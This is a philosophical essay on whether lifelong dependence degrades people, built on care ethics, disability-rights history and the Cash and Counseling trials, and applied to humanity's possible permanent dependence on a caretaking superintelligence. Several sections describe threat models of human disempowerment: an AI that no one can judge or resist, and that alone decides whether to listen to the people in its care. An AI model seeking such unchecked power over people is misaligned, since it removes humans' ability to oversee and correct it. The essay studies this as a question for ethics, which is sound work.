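# Is Permanent Dependence Degrading? Care Ethics, Relational Autonomy and Life Under Superintelligence

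## What it would mean for dependence to be degrading

Dependence means needing another's help or restraint to live, or to live as one wishes. Everyone is born dependent, and most people become dependent again when they are ill, injured or old. Many still think permanent dependence is a lesser or humiliating way for an adult to live. Philosophers of care, disability and autonomy have disputed that opinion since the 1980s, and the prospect of very powerful AI has recently given both sides a new case to argue over.

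Harriet McBryde Johnson, a disability rights lawyer in Charleston, South Carolina, had a muscle-wasting disease and needed help to eat, wash and dress. In *Unspeakable Conversations*, a 2003 essay for The New York Times, she described one morning of a trip to Princeton. Her assistant, Carmen, stretched her limbs, propped her up for oatmeal and tea, handled the bedpan, bathed and dressed her, and lifted her into a power wheelchair. Johnson then crossed the street to talk to 150 undergraduates. She enjoyed her life and had grown tired of explaining this to strangers.

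Suppose that a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains, feeds and protects all of humanity forever, and that nobody could manage without it. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison of people who let machines run their civilization to "passengers on a cruise ship". Someone may see nothing degrading in Johnson's breakfast and still recoil from the cruise ship. Either the two cases differ in kind, or the recoil is an old prejudice about needing help, applied to a bigger case.

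### Dependence, autonomy and care

The definition of dependence mentions restraint because people can need others to hold back as well as to help. A village below a dam, for example, depends on the dam's operators not to flood it. Dependence is asymmetric when one side needs the other far more than the other needs it. In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson linked this imbalance to power, arguing that A's power over B grows with B's dependence on things A controls and shrinks as B finds alternatives. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies this rule to AI systems that remember their users. Over time, the system can run without the user's memory of their shared history, while the user becomes less able to cope without the system's memory. Switching to another provider means leaving that record behind.

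Interdependence is mutual dependence between two parties or among a larger group. Some writers prefer this word to "dependence". In *Dependency*, the philosopher Eva Kittay objects that people are sometimes simply dependent and can do nothing to meet the needs of those they depend on.

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own motives and values. People often confuse it with self-sufficiency. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Aristotle considered self-sufficiency an essential ingredient of happiness, and the psychologists Abraham Maslow and Carl Rogers thought the most developed person was the most autonomous, which for them included not depending on others. Johnson's morning shows that a person can be autonomous without being self-sufficient. Carmen did the physical work, but she followed Johnson's instructions, and when she fussed over a scarf, Johnson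 told her it was fine and she stopped.

Relational autonomy is a family of views about how relationships bear on self-government. Some defenders hold that relationships with parents, teachers and friends produce a person's autonomy. Others think the right social conditions are part of autonomy itself, so a slave lacks it whatever his state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes both camps, and neither thinks autonomy requires self-sufficiency.

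Care ethics is a moral theory that starts from needs, responsiveness and unequal relationships instead of contracts between equals. It conflicts with theories of justice that tie a person's dignity to independence and value care for disabled people as a means to the greatest possible autonomy. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Kittay (2020) argues that society should plan for dependency between unequals as inevitable, and aim at a fulfilling life for both the carer and the person in care.

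### Four ways of being lowered

People who call dependence degrading may mean any of four things. Dependence might lower a person's moral status, so that their life counts for less. It might expose them to insulting treatment. It might subject them to another's will. It might also make them lose abilities they had, or keep them from developing ones they could have had. Each of these can happen without the others, so an argument that rules out one may not rule out the rest.

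The philosopher Peter Singer, Johnson's host at Princeton, held a theory that gave her a lower moral status as an infant, but he neither insulted her as an adult nor had any control over her. He holds that a person, in the sense that carries a right to life, must be aware of their own existence in time and able to have preferences about the future. By that test the infant Johnson was not a person, and Singer thought it would have been better if her parents had had the option of killing her. By her account, he was also a gracious host who noted down her objections, helped to arrange her travel and showed no discomfort at her body.

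Although Singer's theory ranks human lives sharply, it gives no reason to think that dependence in itself lowers anyone's moral status. His test depends on awareness and preferences rather than on whether someone needs help, so an adult who cannot dress herself passes even though a healthy newborn fails. Singer did tell Johnson that disability makes a person "worse off", but that is a claim about how well a life goes, not about moral status.

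Johnson's New York Times essay gives a clear example of insult without any of the other three. A stranger on the street would tell her, "If I had to live like you, I think I'd kill myself." The stranger had no power over her, and the remark didn't take away her rights or her skills.

The clearest example of subjection comes from Immanuel Kant's political philosophy, as discussed in *Interdependent Independence* (Vrousalis, 2022). Two blacksmiths have the same skill, output and legal rights, but one owns no iron and has to ask permission from somebody who does before he can work. Even if the owner is polite and always says yes, the smith's use of his own skill depends on another person's choice. Political philosophers call this domination, which means being subject to a power to interfere that one cannot control, whether or not anyone uses it.

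People can lose abilities without anyone else's will being involved. Kant's example was a book that "understands for me". Using such a book involves no orders or insults, but a reader who always relies on it instead of thinking may lose the habit of thinking. Russell's worry about the cruise ship, which he calls enfeeblement, is a loss of this sort across a whole civilization, in which people forget how to do the work that machines have taken over. Rousse thinks the deeper loss would be the capacity to care about anything. He treats caring as a set of skills, including noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and making and keeping promises with others. People keep such skills only by practising them, and a system that settles every question in advance removes the occasions for practice. His argument is conceptual, and he offers no measurements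 of anyone losing these skills.

Johnson needed help because she had lost muscle, whereas people on the cruise ship grow weak because they are helped. Her life is therefore poor evidence for or against the claim that being helped makes people weak.

### How dependence got its bad name

In *A Genealogy of Dependency* (1994), the philosopher Nancy Fraser and the historian Linda Gordon trace the word "dependency" through English and American usage from the sixteenth century onwards and separate four registers of meaning. In the economic register, a dependent relies on some person or institution for subsistence. In the legal register, a dependent has no separate public identity, as when the law merged a married woman's identity into her husband's. In the political register, dependence is subjection to an outside ruler, like that of a colony. In the moral or psychological register, dependence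 is a character trait such as weak will or neediness.

In preindustrial England, the economic, legal and political meanings of dependence were not clearly separated, and the psychological one barely existed. Being dependent meant working for somebody else for a living, as nearly everybody did. Fraser and Gordon found no dictionary that recorded a pejorative use of the word before the early twentieth century. Dependents still had inferior status, and asking for public help was already shameful by the time of the English Poor Law of 1601. But that law aimed to send the wandering poor, who were considered too independent, back to their parishes, and so to the masters and neighbours they had traditionally depended on.

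Kant attacked a different kind of dependence, that of the mind. In *An Answer to the Question: What is Enlightenment?* (1784), he defined "minority" as the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from another. It is self-incurred when a person has enough understanding but lacks the courage to use it. "It is so comfortable to be a minor!" he wrote, giving the examples of letting a pastor be one's conscience and a doctor choose one's diet. He compared the willing guardians of such people to someone who confines them in a walking cart, a frame that kept toddlers upright, and then warns them that walking alone is dangerous. Kant thought they would learn to walk after a few falls. But he granted that someone who has never had the chance to try is, for the time being, really unable to think unaided, and has even grown fond of the condition. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) uses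 the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for this pattern, in which a measure meant to protect people leaves them more exposed. One of its examples is an AI companion that eases loneliness while crowding out the relationships that would have relieved it.

Kant's remark about fondness makes the testimony of dependent people hard to use as evidence. *Bridging Conversations*, a study of dependency in the lives of people with intellectual disabilities, quotes Annemiek, a research assistant in her mid-twenties who uses a wheelchair and has a mild intellectual disability. She told the interviewer that after so many years she perhaps no longer saw her dependency as dependency, though outsiders might. A Kantian could take this as the fondness Kant describes. But she sounds at least as much like an adult describing an ordinary life, and we cannot tell which it is from the remark alone. Kant's accusation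 applies only to people who could do without direction and will not try, so it does not apply to anyone whose need is real.

Kant was harsher about permanent guardianship. If a body of clergy swore to an unalterable creed so as to watch over the people for ever, he wrote, the contract would be "absolutely null and void", even if the highest power in the state ratified it, because one age may not put the next into a condition where it cannot add to its knowledge or correct its errors. A people might accept a fixed order for a short time, provided that scholars could go on publishing their criticisms. Since Kant objects to preventing correction, his argument weighs more against a guardian who suppresses questions than against one who only provides food.

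In his later *Doctrine of Right*, Kant denied the vote to servants, apprentices, minors, all women, and anyone who depends on another person's arrangements for "being fed and protected". Such people, he said, lack civil personality. Vrousalis points out that Kant also required that anyone be able to work their way up to full citizenship. Humans permanently in an AI's care could not do so. Kant made an exception for those who depend on the state, however, so a Kantian would have to decide whether the AI was more like a private master or a public institution.

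Kant put the hired woodcutter among the dependent too. Fraser and Gordon argue that white workingmen escaped that category over the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries by winning political rights and by redefining independence as earning a wage that could keep a family. The new definition hid the fact that most of these men relied on an employer and on the work of their wives and children. It also left the stigma of dependence with everyone who had no wage: the pauper, the slave, the colonial native, and the housewife. People saw the pauper's dependence as "unilateral, not reciprocal", unlike that of the serf, whose lord needed him.

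The explanation of dependence also changed, from a social relation to a defect in the dependent people themselves. In earlier usage, a colonized people was dependent because an empire had conquered it. Nineteenth-century imperialists claimed instead that the empire had conquered such peoples because they were dependent. American reformers of the 1890s tried to spare the poor by calling them "dependent" instead of "paupers", but the stigma moved to the new word. In 1973 the future senator Daniel Moynihan described dependency as "normal in the child, abnormal in the adult", and in 1980 the American Psychiatric Association made Dependent Personality Disorder an official diagnosis.

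This history weakens the inference from needing help to having a weak character by showing that it is fairly recent and was convenient for those who drew it. But it does not show that dependence is harmless. The old dependence that carried no stigma was still subordination, and Fraser and Gordon want to draw attention back to that subordination. They quote Edward Sparer, a legal strategist for the American welfare rights movement, who argued that relying on a welfare check is good or bad depending on whether a better source of income is available. He objected instead to dependence "on the whim of the caseworker". Kittay points out that Fraser and Gordon's four registers leave out the bodily dependence of infancy, illness and frail old age, which no reform of language or wages would remove.

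### What might set a superintelligence apart

If ordinary dependence doesn't have to degrade anyone, a case against the cruise ship has to rest on something ordinary dependence lacks, and there are five candidates for what that is.

1. The dependence is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans stay numerous and prosperous and have lost meaningful influence over where civilization goes. They count as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of getting that influence back. Dependence alone is not enough, and neither is delegation for a time.

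2. Humans give nothing in return. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that AI's need for people can favour AI behaviour that benefits them, so long as people preferentially restore well-behaved systems after failures. The effect comes from what humans give back. It weakens as AI systems become able to restore themselves.

3. The dependence covers all humans at once. Sparer's welfare claimants had lawyers. Kant counted on a few independent thinkers, some of them among the guardians, to throw off the yoke and spread the habit. With the whole species in care, no human being stands outside to help or complain.

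4. Nobody can judge the guardian's conduct. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, considers superintelligent entities that could reason, plan and act at speeds and scales far beyond human comprehension. A patient may be unable to assess her surgeon, but another surgeon can.

5. Nobody can resist the guardian's power. This is separate from judging it, since a prisoner may understand exactly what his guards are doing. On Emerson's rule power shrinks when the weaker party has alternatives, and here there would be none.

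More familiar kinds of dependence have only some of these features, so each can help show how those features affect a life. A woman who needs total care from birth to death is permanently dependent and cannot care for her carers in return, but other people can check on her carers. A wife who defers to her husband in everything may be able to leave. Colonized peoples often could not overthrow their colonial guardians but still judged them. Domesticated animals can do little to judge or resist their keepers, but the keepers usually want something from them.

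## Sesha Kittay and lifelong dependence on care

Sesha Kittay has mild cerebral palsy, a severe intellectual disability and seizures. She does not speak, read or write, and she needs help to walk and to do almost everything else. Her mother, Eva Kittay, described her in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, which first appeared in 2011, when Sesha was about 40. Eva Kittay wrote that Sesha could still grow and develop, like anyone, but that her total dependence would almost certainly change very little. Sesha loves music, bathing, good food, company and affection.

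In an interview with Gesser and Fietz (2021), *Ethics of Care and the Experience of Disability*, Kittay described how her daughter Sesha drinks. Sesha likes to hold the cup and guide it in and out of her mouth, which makes sense because a helper who pours cannot easily tell how much she wants. But Sesha has never learned to put a cup down, so Kittay keeps a hand on it. Kittay finds it strained to say that Sesha drinks "independently". She thinks Sesha wants control of the cup in order to drink well, not for its own sake.

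When people ask Sesha to do things that don't interest her, she also doesn't do them. Kittay counts this as agency, but she is not sure that it amounts to autonomy, even relational autonomy, because self-government requires capacities that Sesha may not have. This makes Sesha a harder case than Harriet McBryde Johnson, who could tell her assistant what to do and when to stop. An argument that Sesha's life is not degrading cannot rest on her running it herself.

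For about twenty years Kittay kept her daughter out of her philosophy, which she used to get away from the subject. In the late 1980s she went to a conference on what philosophers then called "mental retardation" and found that few attendees understood much about it. Her main response was *Love's Labor* (1999), a book about equality, dependence and caregivers.

### From inevitable dependence to dignity

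Kittay (1995) distinguished people who could live independently with help in a few areas from people who are "utterly dependent". Everyone is utterly dependent at least once, and accident or disease can make anyone so again. Customs and prejudices make such periods easier or harder.

Many disability theorists reject this starting point. Michael Oliver argued that economic, political and social forces, not impairments, make disabled people dependent. Kittay agrees that much dependence arises this way. For example, someone may be unable to leave the house because others failed to supply the right equipment. But Sesha would die without care in any society. Kittay thinks independence is a more artificial idea than dependence, since a person looks independent only when we leave out everyone he relies on. The University of Waterloo lecture notes *Kittay’s critique of Rawls* quote her remark in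 *Love's Labor* that the independent individual is a "fictive creation" of men privileged enough to pass the work of dependence to others.

Kittay then turns to justice, where her main target is John Rawls's theory. Rawls asked what principles would be fair among free and equal citizens who cooperate fully "over a complete life". He set aside people with disabilities too severe for them ever to contribute in the normal way. He called the duty towards them obvious, but proposed to work out the central theory first and see later whether it could be extended to them. Kittay objects that the resulting theory suits a world of healthy, working-age adults, which does not exist.

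The same theory also fits carers poorly. Someone who looks after a person like Sesha has less time to earn money or pursue her own plans, so she comes to depend on a husband, an employer or the state. Kittay calls this derivative dependence. In *Disability, dependency, and care*, an episode of the Careful Thinking podcast, she said the idea had shown her why feminist criticism of political philosophy kept falling short. Women who cared for dependents could not be the independent actors the theory assumed.

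Rawls did take some account of care. He counted raising children as socially necessary labour, and he mentioned a proposal to give a wife who does most of it a legal right to an equal share of her husband's income. That would help a wife whose husband earns well, but not a woman who gives up work to look after her father.

Kittay's remedy is a principle she calls doulia, after the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after the baby. The baby cannot repay its mother and the mother need not repay the doula, but whoever cares for a person in need has a claim on others for support, and those others may have a claim on somebody else. Kittay grounds this in the fact that we are all "some mother's child", alive only because someone once thought us worth the trouble. In *Love's Labor* she argued that all caregiving should be paid. She also expected the state to be the final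 source of support, but she told Careful Thinking that she has become less confident of this, partly because disabled people and people of colour have reason to distrust the state. She now puts some hope in communities where people who need care also give it, though she notes that they often need a non-disabled helper too.

*Dependency in Justice* (2020) argues that Rawls's theory is incompatible with some of Kittay's proposals but can accommodate others in modified form, and so can support much of the work that carers do. Supporting carers is probably the easier half of Kittay's programme. A society might pay them generously because their work is useful and still deny that Sesha has any claim of her own.

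Kittay argues that Sesha has dignity because the ability to give and receive care is a source of dignity "no less than the capacity for reason". Receiving care requires some activity, since care fails unless the other person takes it up. Sesha can do this, and she gives joy and love in return to the people around her.

However, this still rests a person's worth on an ability that someone permanently unconscious might lack. Kittay's second ground avoids this problem, because she told Gesser and Fietz that being born to human parents is enough to make someone a person with full moral standing. Parents commit themselves to a newborn before they know what it will be able to do, and she thinks we have a similar basic commitment to every human being. She likes the story of a woman who adopted a boy with very severe disabilities and answered "He be!" when people kept asking what he did.

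Peter Singer bases moral status on awareness and preferences, and rejects birth as a ground for it. Critics also complain that Kittay's test favours humans. She replies that Singer's does too, because it relies on a trait that humans value in themselves. Although Kittay and Singer disagree about Sesha, neither test considers how much help a person needs, so permanent and total dependence does not lower anyone's moral status on either view.

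### Unequal power and domination

Kittay acknowledges that Sesha's carers have great power over her. They decide when she eats and who touches her. Kittay argues that this power comes from Sesha's incapacities and is there to serve her, so the inequality is not bad in itself. The power becomes domination when a carer uses it to oppress her.

This is narrower than the idea of domination in Kant's blacksmith example, which includes power that its holder never abuses. On that wider idea, Sesha is dominated unless somebody can control her carers. She cannot, but other people can. Kittay could dismiss a bad assistant, and doctors, relatives and courts could step in if Kittay herself treated Sesha badly. A strict defender of the wider idea might answer that this only moves the uncontrolled power from one person to a group, but Sesha is much safer with a group whose members watch one another than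 with a single carer whom nobody watches.

Kittay's narrower definition is useful for telling a good carer from a cruel one, but the wider definition is better for spotting danger before anything has gone wrong. Kittay has moved partly towards the wider one. On the podcast she described a tension between insisting on support and ensuring "non-domination" by the people who provide it. She also objects to legal arrangements that let guardians ignore what a person seems to want. By her account, Brett Kavanaugh ruled before joining the US Supreme Court that hospitals and guardians could do this once a court had found someone incompetent. She replies that a person who cannot manage money or medical decisions still has preferences, and that nobody may override all of them on that ground.

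Carers often have less power than this picture suggests. A carer who can control every detail of a dependent person's day may still be at the mercy of her employer. Kittay says that Peggy, who looked after Sesha for more than 25 years, did the job superbly but never accepted the idea that it made her part of the family, since she had her own. In the United States most paid carers are poor women and women of colour. Their pay is low partly because relatives often do the same work for nothing.

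Help can also weaken people. In her essay *Dependency*, Kittay discusses the psychologist Margret Baltes, who studied old people in supported housing. Residents learned to be dependent when asking for help brought them company and doing things alone brought little response. But some residents accepted help with tasks they could have done with great effort, to save their strength for things they enjoyed, and Baltes thought their lives were richer for it. Kittay calls this managed dependence. She gives the example of Velcro shoes, which spare people with intellectual disabilities long hours of practice at tying laces. Whether such help is a loss depends on what the person does with the time saved.

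### MacIntyre's networks of giving and receiving

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre reached similar conclusions by drawing on Aristotle. Patheos' *MacIntyre’s Revelatory Argument About Disability* (2015) reproduces the opening of his *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). There he complains that moral philosophers since Plato have mentioned human vulnerability only in passing, and that when they do discuss disabled people, they present them as "them", possible recipients of kindness from agents who are themselves always healthy and rational. MacIntyre wants readers to think of disability as something they have experienced or may yet experience themselves.

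MacIntyre thinks people survive and flourish through networks of giving and receiving. Bernacchio (2018), in *Networks of Giving and Receiving in an Organizational Context*, explains that members of such a network treat another person's need as a reason to act. They don't calculate, and what each one gets is not in proportion to what she gives. MacIntyre names two virtues that keep the network going. Just generosity means giving fellow members more than strict justice requires. Misericordia, Latin for mercy or pity, means responding to urgent need, including a stranger's, and it can outweigh family ties. He adds that even market exchange has to rest on relationships of this kind.

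In a passage reproduced on the Australian website For Work / Against Work, MacIntyre writes that people need virtues for reasoning independently as well as virtues for acknowledging how far they depend on others. In another passage on the site, he concedes that the relationships through which people flourish generally also express "established hierarchies of power", and that these hierarchies often frustrate people.

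Sesha fits less easily into MacIntyre's account than into Kittay's. She will never be an independent reasoner in his sense. *Why Care for the Severely Disabled?* (2014) argues that the communities he describes, which form around shared practices, do not naturally include people like her. It also argues that three of his four reasons for caring for them anyway are inadequate, and that the fourth is promising but incomplete. Kittay has less of a problem because she starts from the relationship between a carer and a person in need, then asks what sort of community could sustain it.

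### Objections to care ethics

Friedrich Nietzsche called the morality of pity and humility a "slave morality", suited to the weak. Kittay considers the same charge against care ethics, which comes from work done mostly by women while men kept them subordinate. Why should disabled people, who are trying to escape subordination, adopt such an ethics? She answers that subordinate people may see value where their superiors saw none, and that listening to them may also stop newly powerful groups from copying the old ones. The independent living movement, for instance, defines independence as making one's own decisions with hired help. Kittay asks what has become of the independence of the helpers who do the washing and dressing, whom the philosopher Annette Baier called the "moral proletariat".

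This refutes the idea that a value must be bad because oppressed people held it, but it does not show that the value is good. People with few choices can come to prize whatever they have to do anyway, so the only way to find out whether a value is good is to examine it on its own.

Other critics say that care ethics accepts inequality, and that mother and child are a poor model for a disabled adult and her assistant. Kittay replies that adults are often unequal too, for example when they are ill or deal with an expert. She follows Baier in saying that we pretend when we treat children simply as future adults and dying people as their earlier, stronger selves. This pretence may protect them, but it hides the question of how we should deal with people who have much less power than we do, or much more.

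Heffernan argues in *What Remains Unsaid* that reminding everybody of their common vulnerability does little about the inequalities disabled people face. This is a fair objection to the reminder alone, but Kittay also wants people to be entitled to attendants, equipment, suitable housing and adapted vans. No equal opportunity law could make Sesha self-supporting, so a right to compete on equal terms is of very little use to her.

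Care ethics may also demand too much of both carers and the people they care for. On the podcast Kittay insisted that the person who receives care has to complete it, and in her 2011 paper she writes of receiving it "graciously". A disabled woman who employs an assistant might reasonably say that she owes him wages and courtesy, but that gratitude is up to her. Carers, for their part, must supply attention and feeling as well as labour. Kittay denies that this means sacrificing themselves, which doulia is meant to prevent, and Peggy seems to have given excellent care while keeping her own life separate. The demand on the disabled employer is harder to defend, though it becomes more reasonable if completing care means only that the help has to suit the person who gets it. Kittay's example is a meal served in a humiliating way, which relieves hunger but in her view isn't care.

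Kittay wrote in *Love's Labor* that when Sesha is ill, her family cannot tell what hurts or what the pain is like. Clifford (2013), in *When Care and Violence Converge*, builds on cases like this to argue that well-meaning carers can do harm. She borrows from the philosopher Judith Butler the idea that people are partly opaque to themselves and to each other. A carer has to act before she understands everything, and a wrong guess may injure the other person or limit who they can become. Clifford calls this a kind of violence within care. She adds forgiveness as a fifth phase to the four that the political theorist Joan Tronto had identified in care: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and the response of the person cared for.

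"Violence" is a strong word for an honest mistake, and it is hard to say what forgiveness from Sesha would look like. But Clifford has found a harm that Kittay's distinction between unequal power and domination doesn't cover, since a carer can do serious damage without abusing her power. Kittay can reply that care which fails in its aim isn't really care, but that definition wouldn't make the mistake hurt Sesha any less.

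Writing as Stacy Clifford Simplican, she took up another neglected situation in *Care, Disability, and Violence* (2014): parents whose autistic children attack them. She argues that Kittay overrates what carers can do and treats dependent people as constantly vulnerable, when they may be aggressive at the same time. She proposes person-centred planning, a method that disability activists pioneered, in which a wider circle of people help interpret what someone needs and change the community around them. Kittay already does something like this with Sesha by relying on paid workers and activists as well as the family, and the approach works because several people can compare what they have seen.

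### A carer who is never dependent

Kittay asks readers to "conceive of all persons as moving in and out of relationships of dependence". The University of Waterloo notes point out that people are vulnerable in two ways, since anyone may fall ill and almost anyone may suddenly have to look after someone who has. Sesha's carers were all infants once and may all be frail one day. The same is true of the mothers whom the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed as a model for AI, but a superintelligence that could maintain itself would never have been an infant and would not become frail.

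Kittay's case for moral status still holds after this change. She appeals to human birth or to the ability to give and receive care. Both concern the person in care, so it doesn't matter whether the carer will ever need care in turn. Much of the stigma might also fade. The stranger who told Johnson he would rather die than live like her was comparing her life with his own. If every human were in care, no independent human could make that comparison, although people might still compare themselves with their ancestors or with the machine.

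A superintelligence's motive to care for people would be less secure than a human carer's. People who expect to need help have a selfish reason to support good care, and people who remember needing it find it easier to sympathize. A superintelligence would have neither reason. But Kittay does not base every duty to care on shared vulnerability. She told Gesser and Fietz that she must feed her dog because she brought him into her home and he came to depend on her. She has this duty even though she doesn't expect ever to be in his position. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that made people dependent on it would owe them care, though no argument about duties can settle whether it would provide that care.

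A superintelligent carer that needed no support would weaken doulia more than any other part of Kittay's account. It would spare humans like Peggy a great deal of badly paid work. But the people who support a human carer are also well placed to notice when she does harm, and they can withdraw their support. They would have no such hold over a carer that needed nobody. Whether its unequal power became domination, in Kittay's sense, would then depend entirely on how the superintelligence chose to behave. People in its care could at least say what hurt, as Sesha cannot, but the superintelligence would decide whether to listen.

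Sesha's dependence also differs from dependence on machines in whether it could have been avoided. Kittay defends dependence that no society could remove. She also says that unjust institutions create dependence that is "unnecessary and stultifying", and she judges avoidable dependence by whether people flourish in it. Sesha had no alternative to being cared for, whereas healthy adults who handed their civilization over to machines would have had one, at least at first. Their great-grandchildren, like Sesha, would not have chosen their dependence, but unlike her they might be able to learn to live without it, if they still had the chance to try.

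## Disabled adults who direct their own assistants

Unlike Sesha Kittay, many people who need almost as much physical help can tell their carers what to do. Since the early 1970s, the independent living movement has argued that a person who makes her own decisions is independent, however much help she needs to carry them out.

Ed Roberts, one of the movement's founders, caught polio in 1953, when he was 14, and was paralysed below the neck. According to FoundSF's *Ed Roberts*, he then spent eighteen months in a hospital and a polio centre, where, surrounded by nurses, he became depressed and at one point tried to refuse food. His mother, Zona, sent the nurses away and let him make the decisions again. His depression eased, although his paralysis had not changed. He went on to university in California, where a dean assumed that he would move into a nursing home after finishing his doctorate,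 and Roberts told him that he did not plan to.

Kittay quotes Judy Heumann, another founder who had had polio, as calling independence "a mind process not contingent upon a normal body". Heumann later had doubts about the word. In Disabled in Action's *A conversation with Judy Heumann on Independent Living*, she said that Latino communities avoid "independent" because to many people it suggests doing things alone, and that the founders might have chosen a different word if they had thought of this.

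Harriet McBryde Johnson's mornings with her assistant followed Heumann's principle, but she had not always expected them to last. Danforth (2020), in *Star Performances*, recounts Johnson's fear that her condition would worsen or her money would run short, and that she would end up in "the disability gulag", her name for institutions. She wrote that when she heard Roberts speak, he took about 45 seconds to teach her how wrong she had been. Johnson was used to needing help, as she had all her life, but she was afraid of losing control over it.

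### Dependence that other people create

Michael Oliver, a British sociologist who used a wheelchair, set out in detail how society makes disabled people dependent, a view that Kittay partly accepts. Oliver (1988), in *Social Policy and Disability*, starts with the slower, self-paced work that came before factories, in which many disabled people had a place. They lost it when factories introduced production norms and time-keeping, and they were put in workhouses and asylums. In the 1980s the British government would pay to make a disabled worker more acceptable to an employer, but Ford could not claim a grant to make its assembly line usable by everybody.

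Services could add to the problem. Staff came at times that suited them to help people dress, eat or use the toilet. Special schools took children out of lessons for physiotherapy and doctors' appointments, and Oliver thought it unsurprising if those children grew up seeing themselves as ill. Charities gave people things they had not asked for, such as wheelchairs that paralysed people could not use, and anyone who refused a gift was said to have a "chip on their shoulder".

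Oliver also noted that people apply the label "dependent" selectively. If a dependent is someone who does no productive work and lives at public expense, he wrote, the British royal family qualifies, but only its fiercest critics say so. He added that professionals depend on disabled people for their jobs and salaries. This is true of the profession as a whole, but the dependence is still very unequal, because a care worker who loses one client can usually find another, while a client whose worker fails to turn up may spend the night in her chair.

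Oliver argued that everyone in an industrial society depends on others, and that disabled people differ only in degree. He thought professionals had set the wrong goal by measuring independence as the ability to wash, dress and cook unaided, when disabled people wanted control over their lives. He did not expect a market to give them that control. Politicians liked to compare private care to a supermarket, and Oliver replied that many disabled people could not get into supermarkets or reach the shelves. He proposed laws against discrimination, access to official files, and public money for organizations that disabled people run.

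### The Cash and Counseling trials

Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, usually pays a home care agency, which picks the worker, sets the hours and checks the quality. Cash and Counseling offered people a monthly allowance instead. Arkansas, for example, based the allowance on $8 per hour of care, compared with the $12.36 it paid agencies, and spent the difference on counselling and bookkeeping.

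Each person wrote a spending plan, a counsellor reviewed it, and a bookkeeping service issued the paycheques and handled the payroll taxes. Otherwise the disabled person was an employer. She chose her worker, who could be a friend or, with some exceptions, a relative. She decided what the worker would do and when, and could dismiss anyone who did it badly. People who could not or did not want to manage this could name a representative to do it for them.

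Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey tested the scheme on about 5,600 adults and 1,000 children who enrolled between December 1998 and July 2002. Brown, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Cash & Counseling*, report that only 6 to 10 percent of eligible adults signed up, so the results concern people who wanted this kind of control. Half the participants, chosen at random, were offered an allowance, and the other half stayed with agencies. Researchers interviewed both groups by telephone nine months later.

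Carlson, Dale and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being*, analysed the answers of about 4,750 adults. They counted everyone offered the allowance, including many who never took it up, so their figures probably understate its effect on those who used it. The table covers adults under 65 (under 60 in Florida). In each cell, the first percentage is for the allowance group and the second is for the agency group.

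| Carlson and colleagues | Arkansas | New Jersey | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received any paid help | 95 / 68 | 92 / 79 | 76 / 64 |
| Needed more help with eating, dressing, washing and similar tasks | 26 / 41 | 46 / 55 | 27 / 34 |
| Very satisfied with their care arrangements | 71 / 42 | 52 / 35 | 68 / 48 |
| Very satisfied with how they were spending their lives | 43 / 23 | 38 / 21 | 64 / 50 |

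Some advocates for the elderly had feared that frail people could not run their own care. In Arkansas, 56 percent of the older people offered an allowance were very satisfied with their lives, compared with 37 percent of those with agencies, and New Jersey had a similar gap. In Florida, only 42 percent of the older people offered an allowance ever received any money, and their satisfaction with care hardly differed from the agency group's.

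Critics had also expected untrained workers to cause injuries. The allowance group did no worse on any measure of health, and did better on some. Among younger adults in Arkansas, 6 percent reported new or worsening bedsores, compared with 13 percent in the agency group. In New Jersey, 19 percent had fallen in the past month, compared with 28 percent in the agency group. People in the allowance group also reported better treatment by their workers. In Arkansas, 11 percent of the younger adults with paid help said a worker had been rude or disrespectful, compared with 30 percent of those who relied on agencies.

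Unwanted help was one complaint that hardly changed when people employed their own helpers. About 40 percent of younger Arkansans in the allowance group said that paid helpers gave them help they did not want, roughly the same as in the agency group. The other states and the older people showed no clear improvement either.

### Control and the amount of help

The allowance didn't cure anyone's impairment, and recipients still needed others to get them out of bed. If needing help made their lives unsatisfying, changing who directed that help should have made little difference. Extra help doesn't explain the improvement either. Among younger adults in Arkansas, both groups reported about 23 hours of paid help a fortnight. Including unpaid help from family and friends, the allowance group received 97 hours and the other group 120, yet nearly twice as many people in the allowance group were very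 satisfied with their lives.

However, part of the gain may have come from having any paid helper at all, which is a matter of supply as much as control. Arkansas was short of care workers, and about a third of the younger adults in the agency group had no paid help. The two groups averaged the same number of paid hours, but more people in the allowance group received some. Brown and colleagues adjusted for the share of their expected benefits that people actually received, and the allowance group still did better, so they concluded that the extra benefits could not be the whole explanation.

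Two other doubts are harder to remove. The allowance let families earn money for work they had been doing unpaid, so some of the satisfaction may have come from a higher household income. Participants also knew which group they were in. Brown and colleagues thank the agency group for answering questions even though many were "terribly disappointed" to have missed the allowance. Their disappointment may have led them to rate their care, and perhaps their lives, more harshly, though it is less likely to have caused bedsores.

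Studies elsewhere have found more modest benefits. *The effects of Direct Payments on the well-being of older adults* was a non-randomized comparison of 568 older people in England who either received money for their care or used services managed for them. Those who received money were about 20 percentage points less likely to have unmet needs, but their depression scores and quality of life were not significantly different. *The Effects and Costs of Personalized Budgets for People with Disabilities*, a systematic review, likewise describes studies in which people with their own budgets were more satisfied with their services but did not rate their health significantly better.

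People who direct their own care still have many unmet needs. *UNMET NEEDS IN SELF-DIRECTED HCBS PROGRAMS* (Mahoney, Mahoney and colleagues, 2019) drew on 76 case studies of Cash and Counseling participants and found continuing health problems, unsuitable surroundings and family carers who needed a rest. Self-direction has spread nonetheless, and *PARTICIPANT AND CAREGIVER VIEWS OF SELF-DIRECTION OF HOME AND COMMUNITY SERVICES* (Mahoney and Putnam, 2019) put the number of Americans managing their own services at over 1.1 million.

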